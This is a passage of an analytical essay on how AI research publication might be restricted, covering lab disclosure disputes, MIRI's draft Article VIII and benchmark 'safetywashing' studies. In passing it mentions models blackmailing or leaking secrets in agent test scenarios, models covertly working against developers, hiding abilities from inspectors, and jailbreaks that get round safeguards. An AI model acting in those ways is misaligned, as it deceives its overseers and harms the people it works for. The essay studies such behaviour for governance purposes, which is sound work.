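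Soares explained the risk with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with an upper and a lower bound. This keeps errors under control but doesn't make computers faster, so a discovery like that would be safe to spread widely. Probability theory can't identify a cat in a photograph, but it was central to how people discovered machine learning. Soares thought a successful theory of alignment could resemble either one, and that it might take many years to find out which. A reviewer with a few weeks to read a paper couldn't settle that question, so the argument supports either very long delays or none.

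He also gave a reason that mostly concerned MIRI's own researchers rather than outsiders. They had been avoiding some ideas because they had not yet worked out whether these could advance capabilities. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. These are the researchers' own impressions, but they suggest that the timing of review matters. If review happens only before publication, researchers can still explore an idea in private, whereas reviewing projects from the start might make them hold back again.

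MIRI expected that withholding research would make it substantially harder to recruit, raise money, get comments from outside scientists and help other researchers make progress. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) reported that Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, welcomed the experiment because it would produce evidence about such consequences.

The evidence is hard to interpret because MIRI later changed its main activity. In 2024 MIRI expected policy and communications to take priority over research. In its 2025 fundraising appeal, it described alignment papers as something donations had paid for in the past, and a book and its governance team's work as more recent results. MIRI's updates from late 2026 are mostly policy memos and public advocacy, meant to reach as many people as possible. A fall in its research output after 2018 could come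 from secrecy, slow progress or the new priorities.

### Embargoes at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's reported restrictions have a more commercial purpose. In April 2025 the Financial Times cited seven current and former scientists who said stricter vetting and more bureaucracy had made it harder to publish. They said the changes were meant to protect the company's lead in AI, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI had to wait six months before publication. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so its teams could keep contributing to the field.

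An embargo of this kind could restrict capability advances while still allowing their eventual publication. But according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, the scientists also described a different kind of restriction, in which the company held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others or revealed weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

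A comparison that Google loses does little to help anyone build a better model, so the most likely reason to withhold it is to protect Google's reputation. The reason for withholding work on OpenAI's weaknesses is less clear. A paper that shows how to make a rival's model misbehave would be valuable evaluation work, but it might also help attackers, and a cautious reviewer could want to delay it until OpenAI had fixed the fault.

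Researchers at the data company Zeki think that tighter publication rules may have made DeepMind less attractive as an employer. According to Zeki's figures, reported by Nolan (2026) in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026.

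Other explanations fit the departures at least as well. Staff told Nolan about higher pay elsewhere, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies that hadn't yet gone public. A quarter of those who left in the previous year went to Anthropic, which also withholds research, so a wish to publish freely can't have been the main motive for all of them.

The practice of withholding research seems to have spread beyond DeepMind. In January 2026, Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* reported that companies were withholding research they might once have shared, and that this slowed the exchange of ideas.

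### Disputes at OpenAI

In its charter, which Axios quoted in 2018, OpenAI wrote that it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". Later complaints about reduced publishing are about motives other than safety and security.

In late 2025, four anonymous sources told WIRED that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy. At least two members of its economic research team had left, partly for this reason. OpenAI replied that it had only widened the team's scope, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, which excerpts the report. If the sources are right, OpenAI was withholding research that has no bearing on how to build a more capable model.

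A dispute in October 2026 concerned OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, whom it suspected of telling an external safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. The company said that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the company's statement, which also refers to a breach of trust beyond what the three had described.

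The researchers reject this. They told the Journal that they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. In an open letter, which Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* summarises, they say they followed the working norms of the time and coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. They also worry that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right.

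The three had warned colleagues about possible new architectures that could speed up capability advances and make AI systems harder to understand or control. A researcher has to describe the design to explain such a warning properly, but the description may be enough for a competitor to build it. A review body would face the same problem with a paper on why a promising architecture is dangerous.

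In November 2026 OpenAI agreed on more precise terms with outside assessors. One of them is Apollo Research, a group that tests whether models covertly work against their developers. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's account of its agreement:

- OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.
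- Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions and how far readers can still assess them.
- Apollo may publish what it learned from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

Under these terms, OpenAI can still call an embarrassing fact confidential, but readers can see roughly where something is missing. Neither DeepMind's reported rules nor Conjecture's secret label allows that.

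### Which rules a public body could copy

Conjecture and MIRI could act on a finding while it was still in a researcher's notes. A public body would usually see a finished manuscript that co-authors and colleagues had already read. It could ask for earlier notice of sensitive projects, but it would then need staff who could judge unfinished work, and it would risk the inhibition that MIRI's researchers described.

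A public body would also have to explain itself more fully than Anthropic does, because outside authors have only the published criteria and can't ask a colleague what is considered safe, as Anthropic's employees can. But competitors could learn where to look from a precise list of dangerous topics, a problem the NSA also had. A partial solution, suggested by Conjecture's policy, is to publish the procedure and a few general examples but keep individual decisions secret. Sharing withheld work within a trusted circle could reduce the loss to safety research.

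The rule most worth copying limits the reasons for withholding research. Conjecture's policy covers work that could speed up progress towards AGI and excludes threats to the company's reputation, and OpenAI's terms with Apollo rule out cuts made only because a result is unfavourable. A public body could require reviewers to write down which capability advance a paper contains and who could use it. This would make it harder to justify blocking a paper because it showed Google's models losing to a competitor's. The requirement would not expose every false reason, especially when the reviewer works for a rival of the author, but it would give an appeal panel specific claims to check.

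### Evidence that the rules stopped anything

The best evidence of laboratories withholding useful papers comes from DeepMind. Several scientists with inside knowledge described withheld papers that compared models or exposed their faults, much of which would count as evaluation. But the reports don't include the papers' titles, so outsiders can't judge their quality or tell whether they later appeared in another form. The accounts of OpenAI's economic research have the same weakness.

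No laboratory seems to have described a harmful paper that its rules stopped. Describing one in any detail would reveal part of what the laboratory withheld, so the lack of examples doesn't show that the rules failed. Without that risk, a laboratory could still report how many papers it delayed or refused each year and how long it took for someone else to publish the same results. If rivals usually did so within two months, a six-month embargo would have gained little. There is a precedent for reporting the counts, since even the NSA let outsiders know roughly how many papers it had read and objected to.

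## Choosing the test that a paper must pass

A public review body would have to publish a test for deciding which papers to restrict. It could judge a paper by its subject, its authors' purpose, its effect on general capability, the risk it adds beyond what is already public, or how easily readers could use what it discloses. The same paper can pass some of these tests and fail others.

Suppose a team wants to make a language model more honest. It asks the model 50,000 questions with known answers and has it give a confidence figure with each reply. The model gets a high reward for a confident correct answer, a small one for admitting that it doesn't know, and a heavy penalty for a confident mistake. Confident false answers fall from 18% to 7%. The team wasn't trying to improve the model's programming, but the model also solves 4% more programming tasks, because it recognises its own mistakes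 more often and tries again. The manuscript contains the reward formula, the training settings and the code.

| Test | What a reviewer must know | What it wrongly stops | How an author could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Which listed topics the paper belongs to | Harmless papers on a restricted topic | Present the work under another topic |
| Purpose | What the authors meant to achieve | Safety findings by teams that build products | Claim a safety motive |
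| Effect on general capability | How much the method would improve the most advanced models | Safety methods that also make models more useful | Leave out the capability results |
| Added risk | What is already public, and what others will soon discover | The first paper on a valuable safety method | Publish the method in small steps |
| Usability | What a competent team could build from the paper | Code that safety researchers need to check a result | Remove the code, then send it to anyone who asks |

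### The honesty paper under each test

A paper's subject is a better guide to whether the body should read it than to whether the body should stop it. The NSA's voluntary scheme selected papers by subject, which let authors work out for themselves whether to submit. But the honesty paper has at least two subjects. A rule that clears papers on "alignment" would let it through along with the programming gain. A rule that restricts papers on "training methods for language models" would stop it even if there were no programming gain. The body could decide which rule takes priority, but authors would soon learn to choose their titles accordingly.

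The honesty paper easily passes a test of purpose, since the team set out to reduce false statements. Reviewers could check this against a research plan that the team filed before it started. But a reader who wants a better programming model can use the formula whatever the team intended. A good motive is also easy to claim. Some AI conferences already ask authors to discuss the consequences of their work. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) cites an analysis of such statements from one conference in 2020, which found that most authors engaged superficially and emphasised the positive. Another conference, ICML, provides a standard sentence for authors who see nothing unusual to discuss.

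A test of effect directly addresses the harm the body wants to prevent, but the effect is hard to predict. The reviewer must estimate how much the reward formula would help the developer of a far larger model, and a 4% gain on one model is weak evidence. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that many ideas work in small experiments but scale poorly, and that the benefits of several of the most important innovations vary with scale. The reviewer could therefore block a method whose benefit would disappear at larger scale, or clear one whose benefit would grow. Ignoring small experiments wouldn't be safe either. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight top-end chips to produce about half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

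Testing for effect also gives authors a reason to hide side effects. If the team leaves out the programming result, its manuscript looks like pure safety work, and other safety researchers don't learn that the method also improves capabilities. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that authors in the field report failures and null results alongside successes. Reviewers who punished the team for its openness would encourage selective reporting instead. They could avoid this by requiring the same capability scores from everyone who submits a training method.

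Under a test of added risk, the verdict depends on earlier papers. Suppose another team published almost the same reward formula a year ago but never tried it on programming. The only useful fact the new paper adds for capability developers is that the formula helps with code. The reviewer could ask the authors to delete that fact and then clear the rest of the paper. If nobody had published anything similar, the whole formula would count as new. The test is therefore hardest on original safety work. It also gives authors a reason to post the manuscript online first and then argue that it is already public, so the rule would have to disregard their own earlier releases.

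A test of usability lets the reviewer treat the paper's finding, recipe and code differently. The finding is that rewarding a model for admitting ignorance reduces its confident mistakes. The recipe is the formula with its settings, and the code lets anyone run the training immediately. The reviewer might release the finding and the recipe but withhold the code. This would hinder less experienced groups, including some academic safety researchers, much more than a leading laboratory, which could quickly write its own code. Experts might need only the finding, and Scher warns that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to protect.

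A paper can withhold some of its content and still be scientific. Under *Epistemic Norms*, authors can meet the standard for transparency if they list what they withheld, justify it, explain how others can get access and say when they will reconsider the decision. The honesty team could offer its code to safety researchers on request and promise to release it once someone else publishes a comparable method.

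### Two versions of Article VIII

Article VIII of MIRI's draft agreement defines Restricted Research, the AI research that member states would have to control or ban, mainly by its effect and in a few cases by its subject. The broader version, *Article VIII* on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, covers improvements to the methods for creating frontier models, broadly the most advanced ones. An improvement of any size counts if it "would improve model capabilities or the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use".

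Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the narrower version in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their article covers training methods for general-purpose systems that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance" or "dramatically reduce" the computing power needed to develop such systems.

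The difference in wording would decide the fate of many safety papers. These are the most natural readings for six imagined ones:

| Safety paper | Website version | November 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| The honesty method with its 4% programming gain | Restricted, because it improves capabilities | Probably free, because the gain is small |
| An interpretability method that finds unneeded parts of a model, so that developers can build one that costs half as much to run | Restricted, because AI becomes cheaper to use | Probably free, because the saving is in use and not in development |
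| An alignment method designed for ordinary computers, so that universities can afford it | Restricted by a separate item on training with consumer hardware | Free unless it helps developers escape monitoring or the computing limits |
| A reasoning system built without machine learning, so that people can check every step | Restricted by a separate item on other approaches to AI | Restricted only if it would materially advance towards superintelligence |
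| A safer training method that also needs only a fifth of the computing power | Restricted | Restricted, because the saving is dramatic |
| A study of how a model could hide its abilities from inspectors | Free, because no item covers it | Possibly restricted, because it could undermine verification |

Research on hidden abilities is more likely to be restricted under the November article than under the website's version, though the article is otherwise narrower. The website has a closed list, so research that meets none of the listed conditions is unrestricted. The November article restricts whatever would materially advance towards superintelligence or undermine verification, and its list gives only what this "includes", so research can be restricted without being on the list. An evaluation paper that exposes a weakness in the inspectors' methods could count as undermining verification,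 because it might help a cheat exploit the weakness, even though it might also help the inspectors repair it.

### Why MIRI's team wants to restrict research at all

Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but think the limits on computing power would fail without it. The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. To keep the same degree of control, inspectors would have to lower the threshold for monitoring from 16 top-end chips to about five after one year, and after three years a single chip would exceed it. Eventually they would have to monitor ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if it were possible.

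Progress also comes in leaps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. Inspectors might have little warning of another such leap. Scher and colleagues also fear that an alternative to today's deep learning might succeed with far less computing power.

The November wording covers large, sudden advances much better than steady progress. Twelve papers that each save 9% of the computing would together cut the amount needed to about a third, but no single one would be dramatic. A reviewer who used the website's wording could stop all twelve, but would also stop most of the safety papers in the table. Scher and colleagues hope the restriction will do little damage outside AI but concede that it may have to be "somewhat broad within AI", where safety researchers work.

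Their notes on the November article are also broader than the article itself, and would extend the ban to anything that could make AI systems cheaper to train or more capable. Officials who relied on the notes would restrict the honesty paper after all.

### The missing exemption for safety research

The November article permits and encourages research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling, as long as it doesn't advance general cognitive abilities. Neither version mentions safety research. An alignment method for a general-purpose model has no specific application, so its authors could not use this exemption and would have to show that the method falls outside the definition of Restricted Research.

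The omission is odd because Scher and colleagues' proposal depends on safety research succeeding. They suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers have spent years solving problems and broadly agree on methods that work for superintelligence. If the ban covered much of that research, it would take longer to meet those conditions.

Other parts of the plan could stop the honesty team before it had a paper to submit. Inspectors would check that training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations used only approved methods, such as those on a whitelist. Sixteen top-end chips reach the lower figure in about a week. The team could therefore try its formula in a short experiment, but officials would first have to approve the formula for a longer one.

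Later work from the project has not filled the gap. The 2026 conference version by Scher and colleagues repeats the aim of making the restrictions "as narrow as possible" and refers readers to the full report for the articles. In June 2026 Scher, writing alone, studied how governments could check compliance but left open which research they should restrict. *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on the same agreement, omits the word "significantly" when it summarises the restricted work as research "increasing general-purpose AI capabilities or advancing distributed training".

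One of the report's authors admitted in an online discussion that the team did not yet have good answers about the details of Article VIII. A reader had offered several ideas, such as banning any system that still works well when other researchers copy it into a different field. That rule might separate a crop-disease detector from a general-purpose model, but it would also ban the honesty method, because a good alignment method should work in every field.

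### Controlled research, Banned research and the officials who decide

Under both versions, a Research Controls division would sort Restricted Research into two classes, Controlled and Banned (the November article calls the second class "prohibited"). Member states would have to monitor Controlled research and let the division review it. They would have to prevent Banned research and could not assist it by funding, hosting, teaching or publishing it.

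Neither version has a rule for telling the classes apart. The division, with a representative from each member state, would interpret the boundary and answer researchers' questions about it. It could also change the boundary and the definition of Restricted Research, following a procedure set out elsewhere in the agreement. Scher and colleagues compare this to US control of nuclear secrets. Since 1946, US law has treated information about atomic weapon design as secret from the moment someone creates it, unless officials decide to release it. An agency handles everyday questions about where the boundary lies.

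A standing division could correct a bad definition quickly, and researchers could ask for a ruling before spending a year on a project. But the same officials would write, interpret and apply the rule. The reader who proposed the copying test worried that a committee under pressure to relax the rules could easily pretend to have drawn a good boundary. Nuclear weapons are also a much narrower subject than methods that make AI more capable, so officials reviewing AI research would have far more borderline cases.

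Scher suggests that researchers doing Controlled research register their plans before starting and submit their results before publication. Automated classifiers could speed up both steps. Scher expects registration mainly to prevent accidental violations and to leave deliberate violators without an excuse, and accepts that the later effects of research are inherently hard to predict. The honesty team, for example, could truthfully register a plan to reduce false statements and discover the programming gain four months later. The November report would have each state set up a secure way to report and contain such accidental discoveries.

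### The Corson panel's cumulative test

A review body can combine several tests and restrict a paper only if it fails all of them. The panel led by the physicist Dale Corson proposed a test of this type for American universities in the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). It was concerned about technology reaching the Soviet Union, and it recommended no restriction of any kind on university research unless the technology met every one of four criteria. They can be adapted to AI papers:

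| Corson panel's criterion | Possible equivalent for AI | The honesty paper |
|---|---|---|
| The technology is developing rapidly and moves quickly from basic science to application. | The same | Meets it, like almost any paper on language models |
| It has direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques. | The paper describes how to build or train general-purpose models. | Meets it |
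| Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term. | Publication would give developers a significant capability gain in the near term. | Probably doesn't meet it |
| The United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls. | Developers can't get the method from public sources or from a country without similar controls. | Depends on earlier papers |

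The honesty paper would pass review because its capability gain is too small, even though it meets at least two of the criteria for restriction. A reviewer who judged papers only by their subject could have blocked it because it is about training.

The criterion about other sources is especially useful because stopping a country's own scientists from publishing a result achieves little if its rivals can read the same result elsewhere. If the United States applied this criterion today without other countries, it would have to clear many papers because Chinese developers publish so much. Under an international agreement with similar controls in every member state, far fewer papers would be cleared for that reason.

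A cumulative test produces more false negatives. If a dangerous paper meets all four criteria, and a reviewer has an independent 80% chance of recognising each one, the reviewer would stop the paper only 41% of the time. The Corson panel could accept this risk because it had concluded that most university research should be unrestricted. People who believe that a single paper could contribute to human extinction would find the risk much harder to accept.

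The US government later adopted a simpler rule for basic research. A September 1985 policy, quoted by the university association COGR, bars officials from restricting the conduct or reporting of federally funded fundamental research unless they classify it for national security reasons or another law applies. The government reaffirmed the policy in November 2001. The rule has no equivalent of MIRI's Controlled class, so an official worried about an unclassified result has to justify classifying it or leave it alone.

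### How the choice of harm changes the verdict

All of these tests give different results if reviewers worry about misuse instead of capability. Ball and Hackemann argue that alignment methods can also serve censorship and manipulation. Developers filter a model's training data, train it to prefer some answers over others, and add hidden instructions and automatic filters when people use it. These methods can keep a model from explaining how to build a bomb, but a government can also use them to keep it from discussing a massacre.

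Some governments and companies already do this, according to Ball and Hackemann. China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to test their models on 20,000 to 70,000 questions and to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 that a model must refuse. About half of the refusals concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Journalists also watched Yi-large, a Chinese model, write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. In the United States, Elon Musk had his company's model Grok adjusted to match his political views, apparently through changes to its hidden instructions.

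A reviewer concerned with capability would clear a paper on a filter that recognises forbidden topics with half as many mistakes, because the filter doesn't make any model more capable or save computing in training, but a reviewer concerned with censorship might stop it. Reviewers could also disagree about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Someone worried about terrorism would want to withhold a paper that describes a new jailbreak. Ball and Hackemann describe a libertarian view on which jailbreaks protect freedom of information, much as private networks help people in repressive countries get round internet censorship. A reviewer who held that view would worry instead about a paper that explains how to block jailbreaks.

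The honesty method has the same problem, because a propagandist could reverse the reward and train a model to state falsehoods confidently. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung give the real example of representation engineering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity and can make the model more honest or less honest. In constitutional AI, a model supplies the feedback for training according to written principles. The paper that introduced it, "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", acknowledges that the method also makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". Even corrigibility, a system's openness to correction by people, lets whoever controls the system turn it to a new purpose.

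None of these authors concludes that alignment research should stop. Ball and Hackemann point to suicides linked to badly aligned models, criminals who could use models that lack safeguards, and the greater danger from systems that act with little supervision. They would rather reduce misuse through outside audits, competition between developers and public awareness. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend good governance and research on robustness and control, so a reviewer concerned with misuse would still have reason to approve some safety research.

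A body set up to slow capability advances should probably not test whether a paper could help censors. Withholding papers would do little to stop censors, because hidden instructions to a model cost almost nothing and take little skill to write, and the states and companies most able to censor already employ experts. A government with something to hide could also misuse the power to withhold papers. Ball and Hackemann want researchers to publish standard tests for political bias and suppressed information, and such a government could claim that these tests teach censors how to avoid detection.

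### A sample criterion and its weak points

A cumulative test with an exemption for safety research might read as follows:

A reviewer may restrict a paper only if it describes a method for building or running general-purpose AI models. A competent team must also be able to use the paper to build a significantly more capable model, or an equally capable one with much less computing power, and be unable to do so with material that is already public. Before restricting the paper, the reviewer must write down the expected gain and who could use it. A reviewer may not restrict a paper whose main contribution is to alignment, interpretability or evaluation.

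The honesty paper passes because a 4% programming gain is not significant. But the exemption is easy to exploit. Suppose a company discovers a training method that halves the cost of a frontier model. It tests the new model for honesty, finds a small improvement, and submits a paper titled *Efficient Training for Honest Models*. The reviewer would have to argue about which contribution is the main one. If the company uses "alignment" to mean task reliability, it can claim that a more capable model is a better aligned one.

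The exemption would also cover too much even when authors describe their work accurately. If the reward formula raised the programming score by 40%, honesty would still be the paper's main contribution, and the reviewer would have to clear the paper.

The conditions have loopholes too. "General-purpose" might exclude a model sold only for programming, although developers could use it to speed up AI research. "Competent team" could mean a leading laboratory, which may need only a hint, or a group of students, who may need the code. "Already public" would cover a preprint that the authors posted the day before. A team could also divide one significant advance among five papers. A better version would apply to material within a paper and close most of these gaps:

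A reviewer may restrict material in a paper only if four conditions hold. First, the material must describe a method for building or running AI models that can do many kinds of mental work, or that can do programming or AI research. Second, a team with the skills of a leading developer must be able to use it to gain significantly in capability or to save much computing power. The reviewer counts related papers by the same authors together when judging this gain. Third, the team must be unable to make the same gain from material that other people have published. Fourth, the reviewer must have written down the expected gain and who could use it. If readers need the material to understand, check or use a safety result, the reviewer may restrict it only when the gain is dramatic, and must then share it with vetted safety researchers.

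Under this version, the company could publish its honesty measurements but not the cheaper training method, because readers could understand the measurements without it. The honesty team could publish its formula even if the programming gain were 40%, as long as reviewers did not consider that gain dramatic. If the formula cut computing needs sevenfold, as the transformer did, only vetted safety researchers would receive it.

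Authors could still make a capability method look essential to a safety result, and reviewers would need enough technical skill to notice. "Significant" and "dramatic" also need numerical definitions, or each reviewer will set a different threshold. Steady progress by many separate teams is harder to deal with. If twelve unrelated groups each publish a 9% saving, the reviewer can't count their papers together and will probably clear them all. A threshold low enough to stop them would also stop many safety papers with equally small side effects.

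## Measuring whether safety work raises general capability

Under the sample criterion, a reviewer has to judge whether a paper significantly advances capability. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) suggest a way to measure this. They accept that safety and capability are hard to separate in concept. For example, an agent that understands the world better can do more, but is also less likely to cause damage by accident. Authors would record a model's safety score and several general capability scores before and after applying their method. The best safety methods improve the safety score and leave the capability scores unchanged.

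### Two methods compared

Suppose two teams start from the same model and try to make it more truthful. These invented scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Test | Starting model | After method A | After method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 60 | 72 | 75 |
| Mathematics | 50 | 50 | 62 |
| Programming | 40 | 41 | 49 |
| General knowledge | 70 | 69 | 76 |
| Average of the three capability tests | 53.3 | 53.3 | 62.3 |

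Method A passes the test, but method B fails because it raises capability by 9 points in addition to improving truthfulness. A paper that reported only the truthfulness score would make method B look better.

Most of method B's truthfulness gain may come from its capability gain. Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety research to improve safety by more than ordinary progress would have. Suppose that, among ordinary models, each extra point of capability comes with 1.5 points of truthfulness. Method B's 9-point capability gain would then account for 13.5 of its 15 points of truthfulness, leaving only 1.5 unexplained. Capability explains none of method A's 12-point truthfulness gain.

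Hendrycks and Mazeika also write about improving a "safety-capabilities ratio". This ratio is more useful to a researcher choosing a project than to a body trying to slow AI. A method that added 36 points of truthfulness and 18 of capability would have a better ratio than method B, but would raise capability twice as much. Their stricter advice, to avoid general capability gains altogether, is closer to what such a body wants.

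### How Ren and colleagues compared the benchmarks

The comparison is informative only if the safety score measures something other than capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked this for many safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing models. They worked as follows:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. This gave a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark.
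2. They rescaled each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark would not count for more just because its scores were more spread out.
3. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of columns along which the models differ most. A model's capability score is the weighted sum of its 12 rescaled scores, *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂.
4. They adjusted each safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model. Then they calculated the Spearman correlation between the safety scores and the capability scores, which compares the order of the models on the two lists.

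A Spearman correlation is 100% if the two orders are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. Without ties, the formula is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If two lists rank five models identically except that the top two are swapped, the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90%.

The single capability score accounted for most of the differences between models on the 12 benchmarks. It captured 70.8% of the variance among the chat models and 78.3% in a separate analysis of 27 base models, which lack the extra training that makes a model a chat assistant.

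To judge what counts as a high correlation, Ren and colleagues compared the capability benchmarks with one another and found an average of 67.5%. They treated anything below 40% as low. These are some of their results for chat models:

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long texts (used in research on supervising very capable models). | 88.8% |
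| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral considerations. | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions. | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives the kind of answers that people prefer. | 78.7% |
| RMS calibration error | Its confidence matches how often it is right. | 20.1% |
| GCG | It resists jailbreaks found by automatic search. | −28.4% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | It avoids stereotypes when the text leaves the answer open. | −37.3% |
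| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the answer a user prefers. | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons. | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. Scores had similar correlations with the computing power used in training, which they could estimate for 21 of the chat models. A developer could therefore raise many "safety" scores just by training a larger model. More capable models were more sycophantic and had more knowledge useful for weapons.

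A benchmark's subject did not reliably indicate how strongly its scores correlated with general capability. ANLI and GCG both test how well a model handles inputs meant to defeat it, but only ANLI, a set of questions written to fool earlier models, had a strong correlation (81.5%). A reviewer who relied on the word "robustness" would have treated the two alike.

### How capability work gets a safety label

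Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as progress on safety. They describe three ways this happens, none of which requires anyone to lie. People may assume a paper is about safety because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher wrote it. Companies try to look responsible by reporting safety scores that rise with capability. Researchers describe ordinary capability work as safety work to appeal to funders.

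A score's definition can also make a capability gain look like a safety gain. The Brier score is a common measure of calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. It is the average squared gap between the probability a model gives its answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that is 60% sure of every answer and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is 90% sure and right 90% of the time. But the first has a Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the second 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, where lower is better. The second looks better calibrated only because it answers more questions correctly. Among the chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy.

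A simple remedy is to hold the model constant, as in the example of methods A and B. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers would keep doing this voluntarily. Early researchers on robustness to corrupted inputs used measures that controlled for capability, but later ones returned to measures that didn't. Ren and colleagues prefer benchmarks designed to exclude capability. A review body, however, could require both sets of scores.

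### What later studies confirm and dispute

The models in Ren and colleagues' 2024 NeurIPS study are now old, but Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) partly confirm its result in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of the benchmarks for their main analysis. Model rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with rankings on other tests of the same safety concept. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was negative. The findings were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

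Ren and colleagues found that most bias benchmarks were fairly independent of capability, but they warned about the BBQ questions that can be answered from the text. Scores on those questions had a 76.8% correlation with capability, and Google DeepMind had reported them as a safety result. Desai and colleagues later found that BBQ's accuracy score agreed better with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. Companies often report that score as their only bias result when they release a model.

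Other evidence suggests that safe behaviour and capability are less closely connected than many benchmark scores imply. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models behave unsafely in areas such as cybersecurity, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular measure of general ability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined models that act as agents. Models with more knowledge tended to complete more ordinary tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but behave worse in fictional scenarios that gave them a reason to blackmail someone or leak secrets (−0.44). The second correlation weakened to −0.16 when the researchers expanded the group from 21 models to 40.

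Wang and colleagues also show that small samples can mislead. They found an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation across 18 models was 0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The 26 chat models in *Safetywashing* are a larger but still small sample. Even if the models were independent, a true correlation of zero would often come out as 20% or −20% by chance. The correlations of around 80% are therefore much more reliable than the differences among the low ones.

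### Why a correlation can't decide a paper's fate

A safety benchmark's correlation with general capability across models does not show whether a particular paper's method raises capability. A method could raise a model's TruthfulQA score without making it more capable, even though the two usually rise together. Another could improve resistance to jailbreaks, which has a low correlation with capability, and also make the model much better at mathematics. Reviewers can use the correlation to decide when to be suspicious of a safety claim, but only an experiment on the method can confirm the suspicion.

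Even for benchmarks, the correlations don't show causation. A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the study authors' post about their results, pointed out that newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so the two could rise together without either causing the other. The commenter added that including more models with special safety training could lower a benchmark's correlation. One of the study's authors agreed that the correlations aren't causal and might not hold for later models. According to the post, TruthfulQA seemed to depend less on scale among weaker models.

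A before-and-after comparison gives much better evidence of cause, as long as the authors also give a copy of the starting model the same amount of ordinary training. Otherwise the extra training alone might explain the gain. The one-point rise after method A could also easily be noise, because a score near 40% on a 500-question programming test has a standard error of about 2 points.

### Gains that the scores would miss

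The comparison covers only the version of the method that the authors trained. Another team could change the method to reward correct programs instead of truthful answers, and get a capability gain that the paper doesn't report. Scher's warning about scale also applies, and a university team couldn't afford to try its method on a much larger model. Reviewers could ask for results at three or four smaller sizes and look for a trend, but the trend might not continue at larger sizes.

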